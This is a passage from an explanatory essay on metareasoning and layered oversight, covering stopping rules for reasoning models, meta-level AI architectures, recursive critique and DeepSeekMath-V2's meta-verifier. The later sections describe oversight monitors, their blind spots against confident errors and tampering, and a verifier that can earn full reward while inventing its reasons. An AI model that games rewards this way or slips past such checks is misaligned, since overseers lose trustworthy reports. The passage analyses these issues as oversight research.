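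One problem Conitzer and Sandholm studied is how to divide thinking time among several tasks. In their example, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much it would save for any amount of computing time. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for example by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city and save 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan because the third city's routes improve little until the computer has worked on them for a long time. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty goes away if extra time always brings diminishing returns, but many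 algorithms have a setup phase in which nothing improves.

Another problem is how to divide effort among options when the agent will choose only one. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper and has time for two tests. Its best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. Copper is worth less than silver, so a copper test is useless once the robot has found silver. In problems of this kind, even choosing the best first test is NP-hard, including when the agent can test each option only once and every result is −1, 0 or 1.

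The last problem is working out what situation the agent is in. A robot meets a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because only that test can identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two, it should first drop something and listen for it to land. The result shows which test to run next, though it can't identify the gap. The one-step rule would choose the wrong first test here. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is PSPACE-hard in general, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

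These results concern the worst case, and approximate answers are often good enough. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend the results as an argument against metareasoning. Their suggestions for further research include "meta-metareasoning algorithms to control the meta-reasoning". The same limit as before would apply to the value of such algorithms. A controller that uses a lot of computation leaves more for a third level to save, but a designer can often save most of that computation by using a cruder controller.

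### Leaving the choice to the designer

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that the trouble comes from trying to optimise each decision separately. Like Ortega and colleagues, they note that finding the best sequence of computations before an action is often harder than the original problem. They suggest choosing the best program instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in the environment it is meant for. Hüllermeier and colleagues write this as

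P_opt = argmax V(f(P, M), E, U), over all programs P that can run on M.

Here M is the machine, f(P, M) is the behaviour produced by running P on M, and V is that behaviour's average score in the environment E under the performance measure U.

A program's score already reflects the time it spends on every level of thinking. In the example of options A and B, each row of the table is a program. A designer choosing only among these would pick the one with a third level, because its score of 0.36 is the highest. If the time spent on a fourth level outweighed its benefit, the program containing it would score lower and the designer would reject it. Because the designer sets the number of levels by choosing a program, the running agent never has to decide how many to use.

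A best program must also exist, because a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, and at least one of them does at least as well as all the others (Russell 2017, *Defining Intelligence*). Lipman's model put no such limit on what a person could compute, so he had to continue into the transfinite ordinals before the list of options stopped growing.

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a simple type of machine that runs a fixed sequence of decision rules, with automated mail sorting as their example. For unknown deadlines, they used a program that runs, in turn, the rules that would be best for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more units of time, so it usually has some answer ready when time runs out. On a machine four times as fast, this program sorted more letters, and more accurately, than programs designed for each particular rate of arrival.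 The extra speed removed the need to predict how much time the agent would have. But when there is no deadline and delay lowers the value of an answer at a steady rate, the program can't determine when to stop unless someone gives it a target for how good the answer should be.

The designer has to supply that target and decide how long to search for a good program, which is also a decision about how much to deliberate. Bounded optimality therefore ends the regress for the agent but moves the problem to the designer. This can still be worthwhile because the designer does the work once and the agent benefits every time. If developing the third level in the table takes 1,000 units, its gain of 0.06 per problem makes up for that after about 17,000 problems. A program is also good enough if its advantage over the alternatives outweighs the effort of finding it, even if it isn't the best one possible.

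Bounded optimality also has serious limits. A program that is optimal for one environment may do badly in another, and the designer may be wrong about which environment the agent will face. Russell and Subramanian add that an agent that learns may have no stable best program, since it might have to keep rewriting itself. They also think strict bounded optimality will be hard to achieve for anything much more complex than their own examples.

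### Language models that learn when to stop

Reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, often keep reasoning after their answer has stopped changing. Developers can train a stopping rule in advance, much as Callaway and colleagues did, so that the model needs little or no computation for metareasoning while it works.

Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) apply the value of computation directly in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*. They score an answer as y − λC, where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, C is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model generated, and λ is the penalty per token. With a penalty of 0.00001, another 5,000 tokens are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points.

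BELT uses a small network to read a model's internal activity and make four predictions: whether the current answer is correct, whether the final answer will be correct, whether a correct answer will be available at any later point, and whether the current answer matches the final one. A simple rule uses these predictions to decide whether to stop. A low chance that the current answer is correct is a reason to continue only if a later answer is more likely to be correct. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems from outside its training data, BELT cut token use by 41% for one model and 51% for another, with no loss of accuracy. The predictions don't depend on the price of a token, so when the price changes, only the rule needs refitting.

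Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, trained the model itself to stop reasoning. They took 1,000 recorded chains of reasoning and asked the model for its answer at up to 40 points in each. They then trained it to stop at the point where every later answer matched the final one, whether or not that answer was correct. This fits the theory, because more reasoning has no value if it won't change the answer. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the average length fell by 40%, from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. Cutting the original model off at 4,096 tokens used more tokens on average and lowered accuracy to 87.7%.

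Brown and colleagues also tested DEER, a method that generates trial answers along the way and stops when the model is confident in one. In its lower-token setting, DEER used 3,153 tokens, including the trial answers. It scored 94.8% on a slightly stricter measure of accuracy, against 94.4% for Settle, so the extra tokens may have improved accuracy a little. Models may already have some ability to stop before any such training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, conclude that reasoning models have this ability but that the usual way of generating text hides it.

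Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found less encouraging results in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*. They compared ten stopping methods, not including BELT or Settle, on five models and eight benchmarks, and counted the tokens the methods used for their own checks. No method was consistently the best. The methods tended either to save few tokens or to lose accuracy compared with full reasoning. On factual questions, two methods lowered one model's accuracy to about 46%. The same model scored 52%, with fewer tokens, when it answered immediately without reasoning.

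An answer can get worse with more thought. In the worst case that Nguyen and colleagues measured, about 21% of later attempts failed after an earlier one had succeeded. Some of this is chance, because a model may answer differently each time, but they found more reversals than chance would explain. So a controller can't assume that more reasoning will at worst waste tokens. But when reasoning was cut short, it almost always supported the answer less well than the full reasoning did, even when the answer was correct, according to another model that graded it. That matters if a person or another model is going to check the reasoning.

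To measure how much the methods could still improve, Nguyen and colleagues compared them with an ideal controller that has access to the correct answers and stops reasoning at the earliest of twelve lengths that gives a correct answer. For one model, this raised accuracy on mathematics and science from 82% with full reasoning to 89%, with fewer tokens. The ideal controller plays the role of V* in the worked example, but it overstates the possible improvement. A model with twelve chances at a yes-or-no question will often be right at least once by luck, and no real controller could detect when that happens.

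Nguyen and colleagues also tried a policy that polls several stopping methods and stops when enough of them agree. It ranked first by their measure of efficiency on mathematics and science for two of the five models, but one of those two had an accuracy of 46%, compared with 60% with full reasoning. Combining unreliable controllers doesn't seem to dependably recover the accuracy they lose.

Stopping rules for single questions also don't address how to divide time among several tasks, as the newspaper company had to. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports in its subtitle that reasoning models "Fail to Ration Test-Time Compute Across Questions". A model may therefore stop at a sensible point on each question and still use too much of a shared compute budget on the wrong ones.

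Explicit metareasoning seems to help most on long tasks, where an agent has many choices about what to work on next. *Thinking Before Thinking* compares agents that have a separate level for these choices with agents that control their work directly. At the main budgets, the separate level improved results in every matched comparison, across four benchmarks and three leading models. Agents with the separate level also kept improving with larger budgets, where the others often levelled off. This was partly because they used more of their budget, so only part of the gain came from better choices about what to think about.

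## How have AI architectures ended the stack of levels?

Researchers who built programs with explicit meta-levels had to end the regress in practice, and they did so in four main ways. A program can build a higher level only on request, have a small fixed number of levels, move up only when the level below is stuck, or let one level examine itself.

### Building a level on request

Computers often run a program through an interpreter, another program that reads each instruction and carries it out. In the early 1980s Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp whose interpreter is also a 3-Lisp program. That interpreter needs its own interpreter, also a 3-Lisp program, and so on. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, Wand and Friedman call the result "an infinite tower of metacircular interpreters", where "metacircular" means that an interpreter is written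 in the language it interprets.

Smith wanted programs to be able to inspect and change the way they run. An ordinary program runs at level 0. If it calls a special kind of function, a reflective procedure, that function runs one level above its caller, as the programmer's guide *3-lisp* explains. From there it can examine the program and the state of its execution. For example, a reflective procedure could abandon a search that has run for too long. If the procedure calls another reflective procedure, that one runs at level 2.

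No machine can run infinitely many interpreters, so *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1984) describes an implementation that shifts between levels. A single processor runs the ordinary program, moves up a level when it reaches a reflective procedure, and moves back down afterwards. It can leave out the higher levels until it reaches such a procedure, because they would all be running the same standard interpreter, with predictable results. The *3-LISP Reference Manual* (1982) includes a program that implements the full virtual tower, since the tower's own interpreter "doesn't reveal how 3-LISP is finite".

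To the user, the infinite tower and the single shifting processor behave identically. As in Lipman's model of decision-making, the description has infinitely many levels, but the agent doesn't have to work through them. The processor stops moving up levels when the program stops calling reflective procedures, but this design doesn't prevent a badly written program from calling them forever.

3-Lisp's way of omitting levels is hard to apply to reviewing. It can omit a level because that level's behavior is predictable. A company can't omit its second code reviewer on those grounds, because a second reviewer is useful only if the two might disagree. Using identical interpreters also gives no protection against a mistake in the standard interpreter, because every level would repeat the mistake.

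### Fixing a small number

Expert systems are programs that apply large collections of if-then rules. As a collection grows, more rules may apply to a question than the program has time to try. In *Meta-Rules*, Randall Davis (1980) addressed this with rules about which rules to use. In a program that gives investment advice, for example, an ordinary rule recommends a utility company's shares if the investor wants low risk over a long period and a recession is coming. Under a meta-rule, if the leading economic indicators have been rising for several months, rules that mention a recession are probably not worth trying. The ordinary rule is still valid, but the program tries more promising ones first.

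Davis saw no reason to have only two levels. Before his program TEIRESIAS uses the ordinary rules for a goal, it looks for meta-rules attached to that goal. Before using those, it looks for second-order meta-rules that could reorder or remove them, and so on. It stops at the first order for which nobody has written any rules, then works back down, using each level to adjust the list below it.

Davis completed about a dozen meta-rules, and none were second-order or higher. This is only weak evidence against higher-order rules, because he spent little effort looking for them. MYCIN, the medical system for which he developed the method, was also small enough to try all its ordinary rules, so even first-order meta-rules were somewhat "a solution looking for a problem". Davis left open how often other subjects would yield second- or third-order rules. He also thought reasoning about the sequence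 of rules was worthwhile only if the best sequence varied from case to case. Otherwise, a person could set it once by hand.

Nothing above the highest set of rules in this design can correct it. TEIRESIAS also uses the same inference program at every level. This saves effort, but Davis acknowledges that the meta-levels therefore have the program's limitations too. If the program is bad at combining conflicting evidence about shares, it will also be bad at combining conflicting advice about rules.

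*B-Brains*, part of Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, describes a simpler arrangement with two parts. An A-brain sees and acts on the outside world, while a B-brain sees and influences what happens inside A. If A keeps repeating itself, B makes it do something else. If A is occupied with too much detail, B makes it take a higher-level view. B can recognise a loop without understanding the task, so the same B-brain could help with many kinds of work. But if B sees only A's activity, it can't compare A's conclusions with the world. For example, if a coding agent leaves out a null check but shows no sign of confusion, B has no signal that something is wrong.

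Morgan (2013) implemented four layers of a cognitive architecture called the Emotion Machine (built-in reactions, learned reactions, deliberation and reflection). Morgan then added a fifth layer that plans how to control the fourth, and inferred that the same method would allow any number of reflective layers. This removes a technical obstacle to a sixth layer but isn't a reason to build one.

SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", is a more recent architecture with a single metacognitive module. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) proposed it, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), SOFAI works as follows.

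1. A new problem goes to a fast solver, which relies on past experience and takes a constant amount of time.
2. The fast solver gives the metacognitive module a proposed solution and a level of confidence in it.
3. The module uses that solution or calls a slow solver, which never starts work without such a call.

The module takes account of the quality of the solution, the available resources and how well each solver has done before. It doesn't favor slower solvers by default, because a fast solver with enough experience may handle some tasks better. When the solvers can handle a whole sequence of decisions, the module can run once for the sequence instead of once per decision, which uses fewer resources.

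*Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) tested this arrangement on planning problems, using existing planners as the slow solvers, and reports that it outperformed state-of-the-art planners on several measures. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one, and reports that the combination can outperform reasoning models alone. These comparisons are evidence that one controller with two kinds of solver can be better than one solver alone. However, some of the advantage may come from having both solvers available, and only a comparison with a system that has a second controller could show whether one is the right number. With one controller, no higher level can overrule it if it wrongly accepts a fast answer.

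### Moving up only when stuck

Soar, an architecture from the early 1980s, adds levels while it runs. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom presented it in *Soar* (1987) as an architecture for general intelligence. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), it has since gained reinforcement learning and a memory for past episodes, among other things.

Soar works in cycles. Rules that match the current situation retrieve relevant knowledge, including preferences among possible actions, and a fixed procedure uses those preferences to choose an action. According to the Soar manual, the program reaches an impasse when its rules don't directly supply the knowledge it needs to continue.

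Suppose a Soar program maintaining the billing software has two ways to look up a customer's address and no rule that favours either. The fixed procedure can't choose between them, so Soar creates a substate, a separate workspace for resolving this impasse. There it might work through what each method would do. If it gets stuck again, it creates another substate, forming a stack. Soar removes a substate once its results resolve the impasse, according to Wikipedia's *Soar (cognitive architecture)*.

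Soar also stores the result as a new rule. The next time the same choice comes up, the rule resolves it without an impasse, so the program needs fewer substates as it gains experience.

Soar deliberates when its knowledge doesn't determine a choice and acts otherwise. It never has to evaluate whether more thought would be clearly better, so it avoids one objection to Lin's account of when to stop deliberating.

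The disadvantage is that an impasse is a poor measure of how much a decision matters. Soar may create a substate to break a tie between two nearly equal options when further thought has almost no value. It may also act immediately on a bad rule that points firmly to one option. If the billing program had a rule that customer records always exist, it would leave out the null check without reaching an impasse, so the mistake would not trigger review at a higher level. Moving up only at an impasse suits a system that can detect gaps in its knowledge, but it offers little protection against confident errors.

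### Letting one level examine itself

In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) proposes three layers of control. The reactive layer responds automatically to the agent's surroundings. The deliberative layer builds and compares possible plans before the agent acts. The third layer, meta-management, monitors and adjusts the deliberative one. For example, it might detect that the agent is wasting time on problems it can't solve, or that pursuing one goal is interfering with another. Sloman thinks this layer is useful partly because an agent's stored plans and habits change over time, so a way of deliberating that worked early on may work badly later.

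If deliberation needs meta-management, meta-management seems to need "meta-meta-management". Sloman replies that three layers may be enough if meta-management can apply its monitoring and self-modification to itself. Developers of language models have similarly trained one model to verify both work and reports of the kind it produces.

This limits the number of kinds of layer but not the number of checks. A meta-manager that reviews its own decision could go on to review the review. Sloman acknowledges that a system probably can't monitor everything, since that would require an infinite regress of monitors. Some processes may also need to run too fast to be monitored. Meta-management might therefore have to rely on simplified and possibly misleading reports from the levels below. Sloman compares this to the position of senior managers in a large organisation.

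A layer that examines itself can also be wrong about what it finds. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, treats introspection as a kind of perception, with the same potential for error. Some philosophers hold that people can't be mistaken about how things seem to them. Sloman considers this as trivial as saying that a voltmeter can't be wrong about what voltage it reports. The actual voltage may still be different.

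Perlis describes another way to do without a separate meta-level. His "active logic" is a reasoning program that keeps track of time, and each of its steps examines what the previous step inferred. If that step contained both a statement and its negation, the next step records a contradiction, using the same machinery that draws ordinary conclusions. The program's latest step is always unexamined, because only the following step can examine it.

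It is harder for a process to recognise that it is taking too long and stop itself, including the reasoning that led it to stop. Perlis thought this would be useful because the program could "get out of its own way". By 2008 he and his colleagues had not built such a program, though they had not tried very hard.

### Comparing the four devices

| Device | Examples | What brings in a higher level | What ends the ascent | What the design gives up |
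|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build on request | 3-Lisp | The program calls a reflective procedure | The program makes no more such calls | A second opinion, because the standard levels are identical |
| Fix a small number | Meta-rules as used, B-brain, SOFAI | The designer supplies it in advance | The designer has supplied no more | Correction of the top level |
| Move up when stuck | Soar | The rules don't supply enough knowledge | A result resolves the impasse | Review of confident mistakes |
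| Examine itself | Meta-management | The layer monitors its own activity | Limits on what it can monitor | An independent view of its own faults |

For managing effort, the choice depends mainly on how well the object level detects its own difficulties. If it usually detects when it is stuck, moving up a level only at an impasse avoids supervising routine decisions. If it often makes errors with high confidence or wastes time without detecting it, a permanent controller may be worth the computation it regularly uses. Designers who fix the number of levels in advance also follow the principle of bounded optimality, provided they choose the number by comparing how whole programs perform.

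A system could also combine these approaches, using a fixed controller and adding levels only when the controller is stuck. Sloman points out that adding a monitor is often simpler than designing one mechanism to handle every circumstance, and that the monitor may need its own monitor. In principle this allows any number of layers, though Sloman expects practical limits.

Each device still depends on some process that runs without prior deliberation about whether to run it. In Soar, for example, this is the fixed procedure that interprets preferences. Doyle (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, describes such processes in general. An agent can guide its reasoning directly, or it can choose "laws of thought" that determine what reasoning happens automatically. The way the agent is built gives it some minimum of rationality that takes no time or attention, and deliberation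 can improve on that minimum.

That is a reasonable place to stop if the worst outcome is some wasted computation, but a less satisfactory one if someone may have tampered with the automatic process.

### When a level may be under attack

Most of these architectures manage effort or correct accidental failures, and they assume their controlling parts are trustworthy. *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) drops this assumption. Kennedy argues that a single meta-level at the top of a hierarchy is vulnerable because it can't monitor its own operation independently. In Kennedy's design, several meta-levels monitor each other as well as the object level, so there is no top level and no need for an endless series of higher ones.

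Kennedy tested a simple version in a virtual world where a vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges its energy supply. With two meta-levels, the system learned to protect itself in three phases:

1. In a protected environment, both meta-levels learned which of the program's rules normally fire during different activities.
2. They took turns observing each other detect and repair attacks on the object level. Each could then recognise the other's normal behaviour.
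3. In normal operation, attacks could affect any part of the system, including the meta-levels.

A meta-level diagnosed a fault when the pattern of rules differed from what it had learned and conditions in the virtual world unexpectedly got worse. It then replaced the faulty component with a trusted backup. Kennedy deliberately introduced faults and reports that this repair worked.

In this kind of design, the meta-levels have to run at the same time, because if each waits for the one below to hand over control, a single failure could shut down everything above it. They also need different models or methods for judging the object level. Kennedy points out that a second meta-level with the same knowledge and methods as the first provides no grounds for questioning the first one's conclusions.

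Mutual supervision takes extra computing time, and a mistaken intervention can harm the task. Two meta-levels may each identify the other as faulty. For ordinary failures, Kennedy suggests that the first meta-level to decide should temporarily block the others, which can evaluate its action once it has made some progress. But a hostile meta-level could do rapid damage in that time, so a majority vote may be safer. Kennedy showed that three meta-levels could learn to monitor each other and coordinate by voting in a restricted artificial environment, but regarded large real systems as a significant challenge.

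Sloman notes that an intruder would have to disable all the monitors at once to avoid detection. This is an advantage over a single top level when the threat comes from outside and has to break into each monitor separately. It helps much less against a fault that was already present during training, because the meta-levels would learn to treat its effects as normal. The design also relies on a safe training environment and uncorrupted backups, and the meta-levels can't verify either by monitoring each other.

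## Is it easier to check a critique than to check the work?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Most people can check a completed sudoku much faster than they could solve it. Developers of language models rely on this when they ask people to rate answers that those people could not have written. If checking a critique were also easier than writing one, each layer of oversight would have an easier task than the layer below, so a fairly weak overseer at the top could supervise a much stronger system at the bottom.

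In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose that critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing the original work, and that each further level of critique is easier than the one before. Their example is a complex mathematical proof, which is hard to review directly. Once a critic has picked out the steps that matter, someone else can judge the critique by looking at those steps. They compare this to managers assessing their subordinates' evaluations instead of going through every detail.

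In the billing example, the claim that a critique is easier to check than the work is more plausible when the first reviewer reports a fault than when it reports none. The first reviewer has to search the whole change for faults. If it reports a missing null check, the second reviewer has one claim to test and knows which lines to read. But if it reports no faults, the second reviewer can only check that by searching the whole change again. Higher layers should therefore be better at removing false alarms than at catching misses.

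### People judging people

Wen and colleagues first tested the idea on 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators. The participants worked through five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, covering mathematics, Chinese reading, English reading, figure puzzles and the civil service entrance test. Each question went through several stages.

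1. Participants answered the question and explained their reasoning.
2. For a first-order critique, a participant read two of these answers, assessed them and chose an answer.
3. For a second-order critique, a participant also read two first-order critiques before choosing.
4. For a third-order critique, a participant also read two second-order critiques. Only the mathematics and English sets went this far.

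A third-order critique builds on six earlier pieces of work, so the whole process takes about as much effort as producing seven separate answers. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with three majority votes that used the same total effort: one among seven answers, one among five first-order critiques of the same two answers, and one among three second-order critiques.

| Source of the final answer | Mathematics, % correct | English, % correct |
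|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.3 | 49.1 |
| First-order critique | 82.5 | 58.1 |
| Second-order critique | 90.6 | 60.9 |
| Third-order critique | 93.8 | 67.2 |
| Vote among seven answers | 85.9 | 57.0 |
| Vote among five first-order critiques | 88.3 | 63.3 |
| Vote among three second-order critiques | 91.1 | 63.0 |

Accuracy rose at every order in both sets, and the third order was more accurate than every vote. But in mathematics, most of the improvement came from the first critique. The last gain there was only two questions out of 64, and the lead over the best vote was even smaller. The last gain in English was four questions.

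Critique compares less favourably with voting at the second order. Across the five sets, a second-order critique beat a vote among three first-order critiques by an average of 1.6 percentage points, or about one question in 64. In Chinese reading, both scored 84.4%. So asking more people for first-order critiques seems to provide most of the benefit of a second-order critique.

Higher-order judges also have more to read. A third-order judge sees two answers, two critiques and two second-order critiques, and could do well just by following the majority. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that a judge who only counted the earlier verdicts would have scored 87.5% in mathematics and 60.2% in English, so the real judges did more than count. This is a weak test because the count gives the first answers as much weight as the more accurate verdicts that came later. In mathematics, a judge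 who simply adopted one second-order verdict would have scored 90.6%.

Wen and colleagues also recorded time and confidence, which are separate evidence of whether the higher-order task was easier. In English, the average time fell from about 18 minutes for an answer to 14 for a third-order critique, while in mathematics it stayed at around 14 or 15 minutes. Confidence rose in both subjects. These times cover only the last piece of work. With the six earlier pieces included, one third-order verdict on an English question took nearly two hours.

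At every order, participants were also answering the original question, and the accuracy figures are for those answers. The experiment didn't measure how well participants could tell a sound critique from an unsound one. It is good evidence that people answer better after reading other people's worked-out disagreements, which is useful for oversight, but it is only indirect evidence for the hypothesis.

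### People judging a stronger model

The most important case for oversight is a person judging a system that is better at the task than they are. Wen and colleagues gave the same participants harder mathematics and English questions, with answers and critiques from two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. The model critiqued its own answers and then those critiques, and people made only the final judgement.

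| Questions and model | Person alone, % | First-order critique, % | Second-order critique, % | Third-order critique, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

The first-order results are encouraging because they show that even a weaker judge can improve on a model's output. People who scored 44% alone on the mathematics questions reached 69% after reading answers from the larger model, which scored 63%. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the model outputs they were judging.

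The third order is less encouraging. It scored about 2 to 5 points below the second in three of the four settings and about 8 points above it in the other. Chance could explain much of this, but scores did not rise steadily as they had in the first experiment.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether another order had helped. In English with the larger model, average confidence on a five-point scale fell slightly with each order and was lowest at the third, where accuracy was highest. With the smaller model, confidence rose slightly at the third order as accuracy fell.

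Wen and colleagues left out questions that the model always answered correctly or always wrongly, because identical outputs would give the judges nothing to compare. That makes sense for the experiment, but it removes the cases where the model is consistently wrong, which are the ones where an overseer is most needed.

### Models judging models

Wen and colleagues then replaced the people with small models not specially trained to critique. On questions that each model sometimes got right but usually got wrong, a first critique often helped. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a first critique raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 from 25% to 40%. Continuing to third-order critiques changed the result by between −2.7 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and the test.

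What the critic received at each order helps to explain this. At the first order, the critic received two answers. At each higher order, it received two critiques from the order below, along with everything that came before them.

| What the critic received | Gemma 2, % correct at orders 1, 2 and 3 | Qwen2.5, % correct at orders 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3, 89.8, 92.8 | 98.4, 97.1, 98.9 |
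| One right, one wrong | 42.3, 46.5, 51.1 | 55.5, 55.7, 52.3 |
| Both wrong | 13.6, 4.8, 2.7 | 1.1, 1.6, 1.3 |

Choosing at random between one right and one wrong input would have scored 50%, so these critics had little ability to tell which was right. When both inputs were wrong, Qwen2.5 almost never reached the right answer at any order. Gemma 2 did so in 13.6% of cases at the first order, but when both inputs were right, it rejected their answer more than a third of the time. At higher orders, it mostly repeated the answer the inputs agreed on, right or wrong.

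This matches the expectation that higher layers have trouble with misses. When two inputs make the same mistake, the next critic has no disagreement to investigate, so it would have to solve the problem afresh. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the exact rates mean little today. But any critic that relies on its inputs to locate errors would have the same weakness.

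### Training a model to check the checker

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge critiques. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, checks them, and then checks those checks.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any issues and assigns a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. To train it, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score a sample of proofs. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. Provided the response had the right format, the reward was

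R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematician's.

This reward is flawed because it doesn't depend on the list of issues. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its third step divides by zero. A verifier that objects to a sound fifth step and gives the proof 0 still receives full reward. The verifier can therefore learn to predict scores while inventing the reasons, and invented reasons don't help a model repair the proof.

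Shao and colleagues addressed this with a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's analysis:

1. They trained a first verifier with the reward above.
2. Mathematicians read its analyses and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported issues were real and justified the score.
3. They trained the meta-verifier to predict these quality scores and to list the problems it found in each analysis.
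4. They trained the verifier further, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's quality score.

The new reward was

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. For a proof that deserves a score of 0, the rules give the following results, assuming the format is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Verifier's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Old reward | New reward |
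|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the fatal error and scores the proof 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds it, adds an invented one and scores the proof 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented error and scores the proof 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports no errors and scores the proof 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the meta-verifier gives full marks to an analysis that missed a fatal error because its instructions require it to accept an analysis that reports no errors "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. It checks only the faults that the verifier reports, which should be easier than verification. During training, misses are penalized through the mathematician's score, which sets R_score to 0.

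After this training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing, while its accuracy at predicting proof scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier measured this quality, and the verifier had just been trained to score well with it, so some of the rise could come from learning what the meta-verifier rewards. The unchanged accuracy shows that the verifier didn't raise its score just by reporting fewer issues and passing more bad proofs. It also means that the extra level made the verifier no better at telling good proofs from bad ones, though it probably improved the reasons the verifier gave.

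Those reasons matter when the system labels new proofs without people, which it does as follows:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n separate times.
2. For every analysis that reports an issue, the system runs m separate meta-verifications, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm its findings.
3. The system then looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
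4. If none of the analyses found a genuine issue, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

This approach repeats the analysis to reduce misses and adds a second layer of checking to reduce false alarms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a single analysis finds the error in a flawed proof 30% of the time. If the analyses are independent, eight of them will find it at least once 94% of the time. But if each analysis of a sound proof has a 10% chance of inventing an error, eight will invent at least one 57% of the time. If a meta-verifier then confirms 90% of genuine findings and 10% of invented ones, and one confirmed finding is enough to fail a proof, the false-alarm rate drops from 57% to about 8%, while the system still catches 92% of flawed proofs.

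In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the system's own grading. But they reflect the whole system, including a search that checked each candidate proof 64 times, so they can't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

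### Why stop at two levels?

The argument for adding a meta-verifier seems to apply to the meta-verifier as well. Shao and colleagues trained it with the same kind of reward as the first verifier, based only on the score. The meta-verifier can therefore give an analysis the right quality score for an invented reason, which is the fault it was meant to correct in the first verifier.

This does less harm at the top. The proof-writing model needs the verifier's reasons to fix its proofs, but the reward formula and the labelling procedure use only the meta-verifier's judgement of whether an analysis is sound. As long as that judgement is accurate, an invented explanation for it misleads nobody. However, a model that gets the right scores for the wrong reasons may fail on new kinds of proof, where those reasons no longer lead to the right scores.

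A third level would also need its own training data. Mathematicians would have to read a problem, a proof, an analysis of the proof and a critique of the analysis, then score the critique. Their time would probably be better spent scoring more analyses to improve the meta-verifier directly. The second level's training already relies on an outside check, which weakens the case for putting another model above it.

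If the meta-verifier's errors are random, taking the majority of m verdicts is a simpler remedy than adding another level. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this choice in *ScalePRM*. They had one model check the individual steps of mathematical solutions, used its verdicts to train a second model to do the same, and tested whether the second model could find errors that human experts had marked. They scored it with F1, which balances accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions.

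The trained model scored 63.9 with a single check of each solution. The score rose to 65.8 when the model also criticised and revised its own check, and to 67.5 when it instead made 16 separate checks and took a majority vote on each step. This comparison is uneven because 16 checks use far more computation than one check with a critique and a revision. A more telling result is that a critique added little or nothing to a vote among 16 overall verdicts. It raised the score from 66.6 to 66.9 in one version of the trained model and lowered it from 65.0 to 63.7 in another.

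### Checking a report against a known answer

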